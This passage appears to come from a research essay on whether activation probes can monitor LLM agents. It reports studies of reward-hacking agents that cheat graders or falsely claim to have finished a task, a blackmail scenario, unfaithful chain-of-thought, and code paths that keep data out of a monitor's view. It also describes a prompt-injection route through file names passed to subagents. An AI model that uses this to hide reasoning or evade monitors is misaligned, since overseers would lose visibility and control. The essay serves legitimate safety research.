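When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, however, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved files that the history had last described as locked and that hadn't flipped since, so tracking flips wasn't the agent's main difficulty. Its direct answers about such files were nearly perfect.

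Mouseli and Moayedi tested this further by giving the agent an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before its command. They used 400 saved prompts and varied only the text that came before the command. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Text before the command | AUROC of the model's answers about locks | Attempts to move or delete a file | Attempts on locked files |
|---|---|---|---|
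| Nothing | 0.87 | 43 | 21 |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 0.85 | 58 | 27 |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 0.57 | 28 | 23 |
| Accurate table | 1.00 | 101 | 32 |
| The model's own reasoning | 0.94 | 52 | 3 |

With the table, the model answered every question about the locks correctly, but it still made 32 attempts on locked files. The share of attempts that broke the rule fell from 49% to 32%, far above the 6% with its own reasoning. The table also made the model less cautious. It checked files 18 times instead of 155 and attempted more moves. Qwen3.5-9B's violation rate fell from 40% to 16% with the table and to 4% with its own reasoning.

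To move files safely, the agent must work out whether a file is locked and then apply the rule against touching locked files. The table supplies only the lock status. The model's reasoning usually also includes a conclusion about what to do, and the action seems to follow that conclusion. When the researchers took finished reasoning and edited only the statements about whether a file was locked, the model's answers about the lock shifted, but its decision about moving the file changed in just one pair. One edited trace from Qwen3.5-9B read "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone.

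### Patching the answer and the action

Mouseli and Moayedi also looked for where information about a lock affects the model. They ran it on a history in which a file was unlocked, then copied in activations from an otherwise identical history in which the file was locked. For an output $x$, the share of the effect that this recovers is

$$R = \frac{x_{\text{patched}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}{x_{\text{locked}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}$$

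They computed $R$ for two outputs, the model's answer to a question about the lock and its probability of issuing the command to move the file. At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, patching the part of the history after the statement of the lock recovered 0.57 of the effect on the command. Patching the same positions never recovered more than 0.19 of the effect on the answer, which depended mostly on activations at the tokens of the question. So the answer and the command depended on different activations, even though both depended on the same sentence.

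In the late layers, a probe on the last token of the question decoded the lock's state almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98–0.99), but patching along the probe's direction recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on the answer. The average difference between the locked and unlocked runs gave a direction nearly perpendicular to the probe's, and patching along it recovered about as much of that effect as patching the whole vector. Just before the command, however, patching along either direction recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on the action. A monitor could therefore decode the lock's state correctly, or even find the direction that controls the model's answer about it, without finding what controls the action.

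*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests narrowing the search by ranking sparse autoencoder features both by how heavily a probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both changed the output much more than removing an equal number that only the probe relied on.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret than successful ones, because the edit may have been too small or in the wrong place. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it navigated a text maze with a key and a locked door. Activations near the end of the model's reasoning indicated fairly well how settled its choice was. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations over a window of up to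 12 tokens redirected 20.8% of choices. Transplanting reasoning text from another decision worked much better, giving the move that matched that text an average probability of at least 60%.

The comparison is loose because the activations revealed how settled the choice was, while the edits were meant to change which move the model chose. Okcu and colleagues also say their result doesn't show that the information is unused. In an earlier experiment with the same model and a similar maze, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that patching one layer never changed the action in 456 runs, but patching all layers always did. This suggests that the model holds the relevant information in many layers, so later layers can undo an edit to one of them.

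### Probes meant to predict harmful actions

A monitor that could identify a harmful action before the agent takes it would be more useful than one that reports the state of a file. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) tested three ways of building the first kind of monitor and got negative results for all three.

The researchers began with a direction that perfectly separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from the original model (AUROC 1.000). But the direction did not detect what the model was about to do. Its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts checked just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply that someone had started for it.

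Probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of such unsafe openings identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, at 0.999. The best probe for whether the model would continue the unsafe behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject area and testing on another gave no benefit in five of six combinations. A probe that had mostly learned the subject would fail in this way, because the model misbehaves more often in some subjects than in others.

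The last test used vectors for emotion concepts in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives reason to expect such vectors to affect behavior. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, strengthening a "desperate" vector made that study's model cheat on tasks more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm. In those cases, the activations would reveal something that the text doesn't.

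Fomin and colleagues agree that the emotion readings in Gemma were meaningful, but they found two problems. When two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the model's states were indistinguishable until the texts diverged, as they must be, since each activation depends only on the text up to that point. If the deciding information arrives in a later email, the earlier activations can't predict what the model will do about it. Steering was also less specific than it seemed, because vectors for unrelated topics such as cats, weather and sports weakened the contrast. Comparing an emotion vector only with random vectors would have missed this.

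### When a reward-hacking signal becomes an action

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* tested whether a signal of reward hacking predicts an agent's next action. The researchers fine-tuned models on harmless data, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of both. They trained a classifier on the activations of the harmless and reward-hacking versions, then ran all the models as agents in a simulated household. The agents could take ordinary actions, choose an easy grader, or claim to have finished the task.

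Among the Qwen models, the one with the strongest signal did not cheat the most. That model, trained only on reward hacking, had an average score of 0.97 but took an explicitly cheating action on 1.9% of steps. A model trained on a mixture scored 0.89 and cheated on 45.0% of steps, while one trained on another mixture scored 0.82 and cheated on 0.7%.

The researchers predicted the next step by combining the activation score with entropy (the model's uncertainty about its next token) and features of the situation, such as the previous action and the step number. They measured success by average precision, which equals the base rate if a monitor ranks steps at random. For bad actions in general, which made up 53% of steps, the activation score raised average precision by only 0.020, compared with 0.102 for entropy and 0.164 for all the features together.

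The result was different for explicit cheating, which made up 2.5% of steps. The activation score alone added 0.109, including entropy raised this to 0.131, and including the situation as well lowered it to 0.111. Flagging the riskiest fifth of steps by activation score alone caught 68% of the cheating, compared with 60% using all the features. The evidence for adding context is therefore strong for bad actions in general, many of which are ordinary mistakes, but weak for the behaviour the classifier had learned to detect. Subtracting the reward-hacking direction also reduced cheating in some of the mixed models, so the signal seems to have some influence on behaviour, although the effect varied between models and settings.

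### Whether larger models and better probes would change this

Defenders of activation reading can reply that these experiments used open models of modest size and mostly simple probes, which is a strong objection to some of the results. In the file-lock task, reasoning reduced the violation rate by 20.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but by only 11.5 for the 14-billion-parameter one. A much larger model might track several flips without writing anything down, and a probe might then find the current lock. More precise edits might also succeed where steering failed. In the reward-hacking study, much of the extra context was in text the model had read, so a better probe might have recovered it from the activations.

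Other findings don't depend on the quality of the probe. No probe can distinguish two scenarios before their inputs differ, whatever the size of the model. In the experiment with the accurate table, the agent's context stated every lock correctly, so even a probe that recovered the locks perfectly would not have predicted which locked files the agent would try to move. A more capable model might try to move fewer locked files.

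Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested how often more capable models make this kind of error. They presented 18 systems with thousands of situations from simulated homes, customer service, web browsing and coding. For each one, they asked separately for the next action and for relevant facts, such as whether the last action had succeeded. GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, chose a correct action 88.4% of the time, more often than any other system. But in 85% of its errors, it had answered every factual question correctly. Among the more accurate systems, this share tended to rise with accuracy, because better models improved mainly by misreading fewer situations.

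The factual questions may have left out something the decision required, so these errors may not all be failures to use what the model knew. Li and colleagues also generated situations in which the facts determined the action. Some models answered every factual question correctly and always chose the right action when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to choose from the full history. Ordinary code that computed the action from the models' own factual answers was right 96–100% of the time.

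## Results computed in code that the model never reads

When Codex printed README.md, the file's text went into the model's context. In a blog post on connecting agents to outside services, Anthropic gives the general rule for agents that call their tools one at a time: "Every intermediate result must pass through the model." If such an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive into a customer database, the model reads the transcript and then writes it all out again, which could add 50,000 tokens.

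Anthropic presents this as waste that developers can avoid. The model can instead write a short program that fetches the transcript and passes it on. The transcript then never enters the context, so no activation depends on it. OpenAI added the same feature with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Programmatic Tool Calling*.

So tool results don't have to pass through the model. How much this weakens the case for reading activations depends on which information is handled in code instead and whether people can recover it there.

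### How a script calls tools

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how a model can call tools from code. The developer marks the tools that code may call. The model writes a Python script that calls them as functions, and the script runs in an isolated container. At each tool call, the script pauses while the developer's software runs the tool and returns the result. The script stores that result in a variable and continues. When the script finishes, its final output enters the context, and the model reads it in the next pass.

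The model runs no forward pass between the script's first and last tool calls, so it has to specify in advance how to respond to results it hasn't seen. In one of Anthropic's examples, the script looks up a file's size, then reads the whole file if the size is under 10,000 and a summary otherwise.

The independence result from earlier, $P(a \mid h, M) = P(a \mid h)$, still holds if the action $a$ is the script. But let $t$ be the tool calls that the script goes on to make. In general,

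$$P(t \mid h, M) \ne P(t \mid h)$$

Even if you had every activation, you would need to know the file's size to predict whether the agent will read all of it. If the model's action is the script, this case is a problem for premise 5, not premise 2. If the action is the set of tool calls, premise 2 is false. A monitor that has to stop a dangerous tool call needs to predict the calls.

Only some agents have a reason to work this way. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic found that scripts cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. In simulated airline, retail and telecom support, where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, scripts raised costs by about 8% and scores stayed the same. Customer-service agents will therefore probably keep sending their tool results through the model. Agents that search the web or process many records gain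 more from scripts, and they also handle the most external information.

### The expense audit

Navid (2025), in *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, ran the same task both ways with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model had to find which engineers at a fictional company had exceeded their travel budget for the third quarter. The standard limit was $5,000, but some employees could have a custom limit, so the model had to check for one whenever someone had spent more than $5,000.

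In the first run, the model called the tools directly. It requested the list of eight engineers and then their expense reports, which added about 49,000 tokens of records, including receipt links and approval chains. It looked up some budgets, added up the expenses in its written answer and named three people. The run used 110,473 tokens.

In the second run, the model wrote a script that fetched the eight reports, kept the approved travel expenses, added them up and printed the totals above $5,000. The response in which the script requested the reports shows zero input and output tokens, because the model wasn't involved. The model then read about 80 tokens of printed output, copied the three totals into a second script that compared them with the budgets, and wrote its answer. This run used 15,919 tokens.

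| Information | Tools called directly | Tools called from scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the eight engineers | The model read all eight | The model read three |
| Expense records | The model read all of them | Only code read them |
| Totals above $5,000 | The model worked them out | Code worked them out and the model read them |
| Totals below $5,000 | The model worked them out | Only code had them |
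| Budget limits | The model read six | Code read three and printed them for the model |

In the first run, the results showed that Henry Park, one of the engineers, had spent $4,891.18. In the second run, his name never entered the context. If he had spent $50 more or $4,000 less, the script would have printed the same text and the model's activations would have been identical. If he had spent $200 more, the script would have printed his name.

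The earlier inequality $I(M;h) \le I(M;x)$ implies that the activations can contain only information that survives in the printed text. Anthropic's blog post treats this as a privacy benefit. In its example, an agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet to a sales database. The software replaces each email address and phone number with a placeholder before the data reaches the model, then restores the real values when it sends them to the database. The placeholders would also prevent an activation monitor from detecting that the agent had copied the wrong customer's details.

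Navid's example also shows the limits of having the data in the activations. Both runs named the same three people and gave identical totals for two of them, but Alice Chen's total was $6,753.62 in the first run and $9,177.88 in the second. The ten amounts listed for her in the first run add up to $6,753.62, so the model probably overlooked about $2,424 of approved travel. In the first run, the model also looked up budgets for six people, three of whom were under the limit by its own later figures, so it may not have finished adding when it chose whom to check.

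This single example is little evidence of how often models make such mistakes. Still, the easiest total to check came from the run in which the model never read the records. The script's rule is one line of code that counts an expense if its category is "travel" and its status is "approved".

### Prompts stored as program variables

A script can also hold the user's own prompt. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a system whose main model, called the root, starts without having read most of the prompt. In the earlier notation, $\Pi$ leaves out almost all of it.

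The system uses an interpreter that keeps its variables from one piece of code to the next. At the start, the interpreter's variables $V_0$ contain the full prompt and a function that calls another model. The root's history $H_0$ contains only a short description: the length of the prompt, its first few characters and how to access the rest. Each step then has three parts:

$$c_k = \text{LM}(H_k)$$

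$$(V_{k+1}, o_k) = \text{Run}(V_k, c_k)$$

$$H_{k+1} = H_k \oplus c_k \oplus \text{meta}(o_k)$$

The root writes code $c_k$, and the interpreter runs it, which updates the variables and may print output $o_k$. The software then adds the code and a short description of the output, such as its length and opening characters, to the root's history. When the code sets a variable named `Final`, the software returns its value to the user. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, the root can print parts of the prompt, but the software cuts off long output. The root can finish by writing an answer or by naming a variable to return, so the user can receive an answer the root has never read.

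Suppose the prompt contains 1,000 short questions, and the user wants every pair about the same kind of thing. The root can write a loop that sends each question to another model and stores the category it returns. A second loop compares all 499,500 pairs of categories and puts the matches in `Final`. The other model reads one question at a time, the root reads perhaps the first few, and no forward pass compares two questions.

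OOLONG-Pairs, one of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, has 20 tasks of roughly this kind, with prompts about 32,000 tokens long. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing and wrong entries. The code can't call other models at recursion depth 0, can call them at depth 1, and at greater depths can call models that write and run their own code.

| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
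|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 76.0 | 21.1 |

These prompts fit easily into GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens, so the method does more than get around a size limit. Larger context windows alone wouldn't make developers go back to putting everything in the context.

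GPT-5 achieved most of its gain at depth 0, without help from any other model. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-Coder, when it couldn't call other models, had to sort text with keyword rules. Code then does work that would normally require a language model, possibly on text that no model has read. Greater depth didn't help Qwen3-Coder on this benchmark. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and so did the models it called.

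The approach has continued to develop since these 2025 models. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write such code. On one search task, they trained it with inputs of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and its performance on inputs of 2 to 4 million tokens closely followed its performance in training. On a task about paths through a graph, the model learned short programs that work for graphs of any size. The same program gives different answers for different graphs, and the activations that produced it contain none of those answers.

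They also found that the root's text on a new task often closely resembled its text on some training task, even when the subject was different. This should help probes, because the root's context stays short and familiar, which reduces the dilution and changes of meaning that affect probes in long contexts. But the context stays familiar because most of the new material is outside it, so a probe also has less external information to find.

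### What activations can still show

Activations can show something about how the main model planned the script. They depend on the user's request and on any data the model has sampled. *ProgAgent* (2026), for example, instructs its model to print and inspect the first result from a tool before processing many, so the activations could reveal how the model interpreted one record. But anyone can read the script, so an activation tool would be useful only if it found something the script doesn't make clear, such as whether the model left out a category of expenses on purpose.

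When a script calls a model, the text it sends passes through a network, so the original argument applies to that call. But the called model is often different from the root model, and a probe trained on one model's activations can't simply be applied to the other's. For the GPT-5 results, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls made by its code. A script may also make a great many calls. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made thousands for basic tasks before the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

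Activations from these calls could be valuable because the calling code looks the same whether the other model reads the answer in its prompt or remembers it from training. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the original results with other models, found that deeper recursion sometimes led models to state real-world constants from memory instead of searching the prompt. A probe that could distinguish reading from remembering would help to decide which results to trust.

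The recursive models that Yang and colleagues study write out every step as text, so each step occurs in some forward pass, and a researcher with access to all the passes could examine it. This is no longer guaranteed when a model runs code in an interpreter. The script's additions, filters and comparisons don't happen in any forward pass, so even better probes won't reveal them.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* contains a good example. In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a script that can run dozens to hundreds of subagents, and the script decides what runs next. Anthropic's sample script checks a project's code for missing authentication. One subagent lists the files, and a separate subagent then audits each one. The script ends with this line:

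```javascript
return audits.filter(Boolean)
```

If a subagent hits an error it can't recover from, its result is an empty value, and this line deletes it. The list that reaches the main model has no entry for that file. The file list is also in a script variable, so the main model can't notice the gap unless it knows from elsewhere which files to expect. Without that knowledge, its activations would be the same if the file had never existed. But a programmer who reads the script can see that it discards failed audits.

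### Checking the code instead

That example supports an obvious reply to this whole objection, that moving work out of the network makes it easier to inspect. A line of Python has an exact meaning, whereas interpreting an activation vector requires a trained probe that may be wrong. The code is also available. According to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, each response includes the JavaScript that the model generated and labels every tool call with the program that made it. Claude Code saves each workflow script to a file, which the user can open, edit or compare with an earlier version.

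Anyone who has the script and every tool response can also rerun the code to recompute all its intermediate values, much as a researcher with the weights can recompute activations from logged tokens. This works only if the script doesn't depend on anything else, such as the time of day. Anthropic blocks the clock and random numbers inside workflow scripts so that a rerun makes the same subagent calls.

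Some checks can be automatic. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each tool declares what kind of effect it has and what it changes. Ordinary software then replays the record of calls and checks three rules:

- The user must have confirmed every destructive call.
- The agent mustn't repeat a write that would have a further effect the second time.
- The agent must read the relevant state before changing it.

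None of this requires interpreting a neural network, but the checks depend on accurate and complete declarations. The cleanup script that secretly copied passwords would pass if its declaration mentioned only the deleted files.

The reply is convincing for a short script like the one in the expense audit, but it becomes weaker as scripts get longer, partly because people stop reading them. Claude Code lets users view a workflow script before approving it, but one permission mode prompts for approval only before the first launch, and another never does. A workflow script may also consist mostly of English instructions to subagents, and reading "audit this file for missing authentication checks" doesn't reveal what the subagent will conclude.

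A piece of code can also depend on variables that earlier code created. In *Recursa* (2026), an agent searches for company agreements in one step and checks the stored documents for a particular clause in the next. Only a verified excerpt returns to the model. To understand the second step, a reviewer needs the documents that the first step found. Saving the variables solves this problem, but the reviewer then has to read data as well as code, and the data may run to millions of tokens.

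Code written during the run is harder to review because it doesn't exist when someone approves the original script. In a recursive language model with a depth of 2 or more, the root model's code calls other models that write their own programs. Outside data can also become code. Anthropic warns developers that a tool result is a string that can contain anything, including commands, which may run if a program interprets the string as code.

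Instructions can also reach a subagent without the main model reading them. The sample audit script inserts each file name into a subagent's prompt, so if an attacker put an instruction in a file name, the script would pass it to the subagent. Claude Code partly defends against this. In one mode, it marks such prompts as computed by a script, and the classifier that reviews the subagent's actions doesn't treat them as requests from the user.

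Watching the program run helps with both problems. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) runs a tool in a sandbox, records the outside inputs available to it, such as files and environment variables, and checks which of them reach text the model will see. A researcher could use this to learn which external information to look for in the activations and which will never be there. But the method covers only the inputs and branches that occur in a particular run, and no procedure can determine everything a program might do from its text alone.

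Remote services are the hardest case. Another of Anthropic's sample scripts checks servers in three regions and stops at the first healthy one. A reviewer can see from the code that there are four possible outcomes, including no healthy server, but the actual outcome depends on the servers' state when the script runs. The reviewer can tell which one occurred from a log of the responses. OpenAI's runtime makes such a log easier to complete because programs can reach other systems only through tools the developer has enabled.

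The log still doesn't show what happened inside the service. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of coding agents, gives its agents one tool that moves files and another that frees up space by deleting a shared cache. Both can look like reasonable choices, so the benchmark records how the files change after each call, which it can do because the files are in its own sandbox. A developer whose agent calls another company's service usually can't record what changes there. If that service runs its own language model, the developer doesn't have that model's activations either.

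OpenAI recommends that the model call tools directly when an action changes something or needs approval, and when each result should influence the model's next decision. If developers follow this advice, the model runs a forward pass immediately before the most consequential actions, and a monitor can examine that pass. But the model may still base its decision on a script's output. If the expense agent had to decide whether to suspend Alice Chen's company card, the pass before that decision would contain her total of $9,177.88 but not the individual expenses that were added to get it.

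## Reasoning that uses written text to carry partial results

In the first run of the expense audit, the model listed ten of Alice Chen's travel expenses in its answer and added them up. The passes that wrote the total could read the list, so they didn't have to go back to the expense reports. Someone who studied only the new computation in those passes might learn how the model added ten numbers, but not why the model left some of her approved travel off the list.

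Most models now write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Later passes build on the text that earlier passes wrote, so no single pass has to do the whole computation.

### Why a pass can run out of layers

Each layer works only with what the layers below it have produced. It processes every position in parallel, but steps that depend on one another have to happen in order as the vectors move up through the network. A network with 34 layers can therefore carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in one pass.

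Suppose a user asks for the capital of the country where Ingmar Bergman was born. The model has to identify Sweden before it can identify Stockholm. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on questions of this kind. In one study it describes, many wrong answers came from models that identified the intermediate item too late, with few layers left to use it. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and rerunning the computation from there could correct these errors. Writing "Sweden" has a similar effect, because the word enters the next pass at the first layer, so the whole network is available for the second step.

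### How much written tokens add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, show that a transformer that writes $T$ tokens can evaluate any logic circuit with $T$ gates, one gate per pass. For example, to compute "$x_2$ and not $x_1$", the transformer first writes the value of "not $x_1$". In the next pass it reads that value together with $x_2$ and writes the final result. The network needs only a few layers, even if the circuit has 10,000 gates in a row, each depending on the one before.

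Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove a similar result for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In their construction, each token records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. The network adds up all the past moves to get the machine's current position, then finds the last step taken at that position and reads the symbol written there. The text records only the changes to the tape, so the network has to reconstruct the part of the tape it needs.

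Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. So the number of written tokens acts much like running time. A recent survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, brings together the results for different amounts of text:

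| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can track, and some more |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

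A few tokens barely help because the model could have written so few different texts. If each token has two possible values and the model writes $\log_2 n$ tokens, only $n$ texts are possible. A fixed-depth circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

These results all let the precision of the numbers grow with the logarithm of the input length. For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the best-matching positions, a rule that stops a position from attending to itself, and a slightly more general form of normalisation. Li and colleagues' circuit result needs only a fixed number of bits per number, but the vectors must grow with the logarithm of the input length, and the weights may differ for every input length. Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

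The benefit of writing also depends partly on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled out TC⁰ = P. If the two are equal, the written tokens would add nothing in this sense. Even without these conjectures, a single pass using fixed-precision numbers can't tell whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd number of ones.

The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they are a weak guide to what a model with dozens of layers can do on a real prompt. One standard hard problem is to apply a long list of rearrangements to five objects and report where they end up. The order matters, so the network can't just count how often each rearrangement appears. But it could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 would take about ten rounds, which might fit into a deep network.

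Trained models do much worse than that. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem, accuracy without written steps mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing among five objects. Models that wrote out the partial results solved it. The researchers also trained some models to predict the same partial results without being able to read them back, and these did poorly too. Both groups had the same information in training, so the improvement came from reading the results back.

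Text that carries no partial results should help much less. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots did no better than one that answered immediately, and dots also failed to help in the file-lock task. Pan and colleagues, however, describe studies in which dots or special pause tokens improved performance, and conclude that each extra token gives the model more depth. That explanation seems wrong for a fixed row of dots. No dot depends on an earlier result, so the model could process the whole row in one pass. The dots therefore provide more room for parallel work but don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

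### State over Tokens

Levy and colleagues argue for a view they call "State over Tokens", in which reasoning tokens are the state of a computation, meaning the information it needs to continue. In the recursion given earlier, $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$, the token sequence $S_k$ is all that one application of $\mathcal{M}$ passes to the next.

They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The person might do several calculations in their head and write only the result, or use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else. A visitor who reads the board afterwards could easily misunderstand how the person solved the problem.

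Their main example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. It starts with $C_0 = 1$ and continues with

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

A process writes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 one number at a time. To get 42, it reads the first five numbers and computes $1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1$. It needs all five numbers, but the text doesn't show the multiplications. Other formulas give the same sequence, so a reader can't tell from the text which one the process used.

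The text can leave out even more. Levy and colleagues imagine a process that computes two numbers at a time and writes only the second. It would write 1, 5, 42, recomputing the missing numbers whenever it needed them. Every written number would be correct, but a reader who took them for the whole calculation would be badly misled.

Levy and colleagues also imagine a process that writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from everything it reads, computes the next Catalan number, and adds 10 before writing. After reading 11, 11 and 12, it computes $1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 5$ and writes 15. At the end it subtracts 10 from 52 and reports 42. This process works as well as the original, but the numbers it writes don't mean what they appear to mean. They suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise serve some purpose unrelated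 to reconsidering.

There is good evidence that real models leave things out of their written reasoning. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer, but its written reasoning justified the answer without mentioning the order. In other cases, models corrected an error internally and left the mistake in the text.

The evidence for private meanings is weaker. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still got accurate answers. These studies show that models don't always need the ordinary meaning of the text, but not that they develop their own codes without being trained to. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on huge amounts of ordinary language may make models more likely to use words in their ordinary sense, but they leave the question open.

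### Changing the numbers a model has written

If a model computes with the numbers it writes, changing one should change what it writes afterward. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They trained it to multiply numbers by the method taught in school, writing out each digit and carry. They also trained it to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum, writing the best sum so far for each cell. The model was almost always right at multiplication when it wrote out the steps, but without them it had trouble with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

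The researchers then took the model's working on four-digit problems, replaced one number, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In one case, the model was computing $8493 \times 7$. Since $3 \times 7 = 21$, it had written the digit 1 and a carry of 2. The researchers changed the carry to 4, so the next step, $9 \times 7$ plus the carry, became 67 instead of 65, and the model gave 59471 instead of 59451. The model used the changed carry, as a person following the written steps would have, even though the original problem was still in its context.

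Of the 9,999 multiplications they altered, 7,383 ended with the answer that the change should have produced. The other outcomes were:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model took a shortcut that bypassed the changed number | 1,291 |
| It made a mistake in adding the partial products | 767 |
| Its partial product didn't match the digits it had written | 496 |
| Other errors | 62 |

The shortcuts mostly involved multiplying by 0 or 1. While computing $7967 \times 1000$, the model wrote out each digit and carry as usual. Changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit, but the partial product stayed the same, apparently because the model had copied 7967. Someone reading the original working would have thought the model used the digits to get the result.

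Zhu and colleagues also removed words such as "carry" and "digit" from the training examples and kept only numbers and symbols. The model did about as well as before, sometimes slightly better. In another version, they replaced the digits with special vectors that each held a whole number. Accuracy on multiplication barely changed, except on one size of grid, where it fell by 9%. So the working needn't be readable text, as long as later passes can get the values from it.

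When they merged neighbouring grid cells so that the model had to do up to three times as much work between written results, it still handled one- and two-digit numbers but almost always failed on larger ones. This is what we would expect if each pass can do only a limited amount of computation.

The experiment supports the first half of Levy and colleagues' argument better than the second. The working sometimes misrepresented how the model got a result, but the carries meant what they appeared to mean. That isn't surprising, because the researchers had trained the model on working that used carries in the usual way. Partial results are also easy to identify in these tasks, whereas in ordinary reasoning it is often unclear which words hold a value that a later step needs. For such cases, Boman proposes a broader comparison of how the model continues from its own reasoning, correct reasoning,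 slightly corrupted reasoning, or irrelevant text of the same length.

### What activations show about a written step

The text shows that the model wrote a carry of 2, and activations can help explain how it did so. Pan and colleagues describe an attention head that attends to the earlier "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5", and neurons in Llama-2 that hold carried values during arithmetic. In Zhu and colleagues' grid task, linear probes could predict the next partial result before the model produced it, but only from about layer 20 onwards. Patching could show whether the product $7967 \times 1000$ depended on the written digits or on the original number.

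Activations can also reveal steps that the text leaves out. In another study in the survey, models wrote placeholders instead of their reasoning, and the researchers recovered the missing steps from the deeper layers. They used the logit lens, which takes activations from a layer before the last and converts them to token probabilities the way the network converts its final layer's output.

Finding out what a written token represents in the model's computation is harder. Suppose a linear probe $w \cdot h + b$ recovers the numbers written by the process that adds 10. Subtracting 10 from $b$ gives a probe that recovers the real Catalan numbers equally well, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show which numbers the process uses. We can find out by changing a token. If we replace 15 with 16, the process computes with 6 and writes 26 next, whereas a process that used the written numbers directly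 would write 616. For a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach", no formula predicts what should change, so patching the activations at that sentence and looking for effects on later steps may be the best available test.

The pass that writes 42 reads 14 but doesn't repeat the multiplications that produced 14, which took place in an earlier pass. Similarly, the pass that writes a total from a list doesn't recompute which expenses belong on the list.

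Within one call, a researcher can recover this earlier work by running the finished text through the network again. One pass is enough, even if writing the text took hundreds, because the finished text already contains the results each step needed from earlier steps. In the expense audit, someone with the weights could examine the positions where the model was writing the list and skipped Chen's other expenses. A probe that reads only the newest position would miss those earlier positions. Where the model had several likely continuations, the random seed partly determined which one it wrote.

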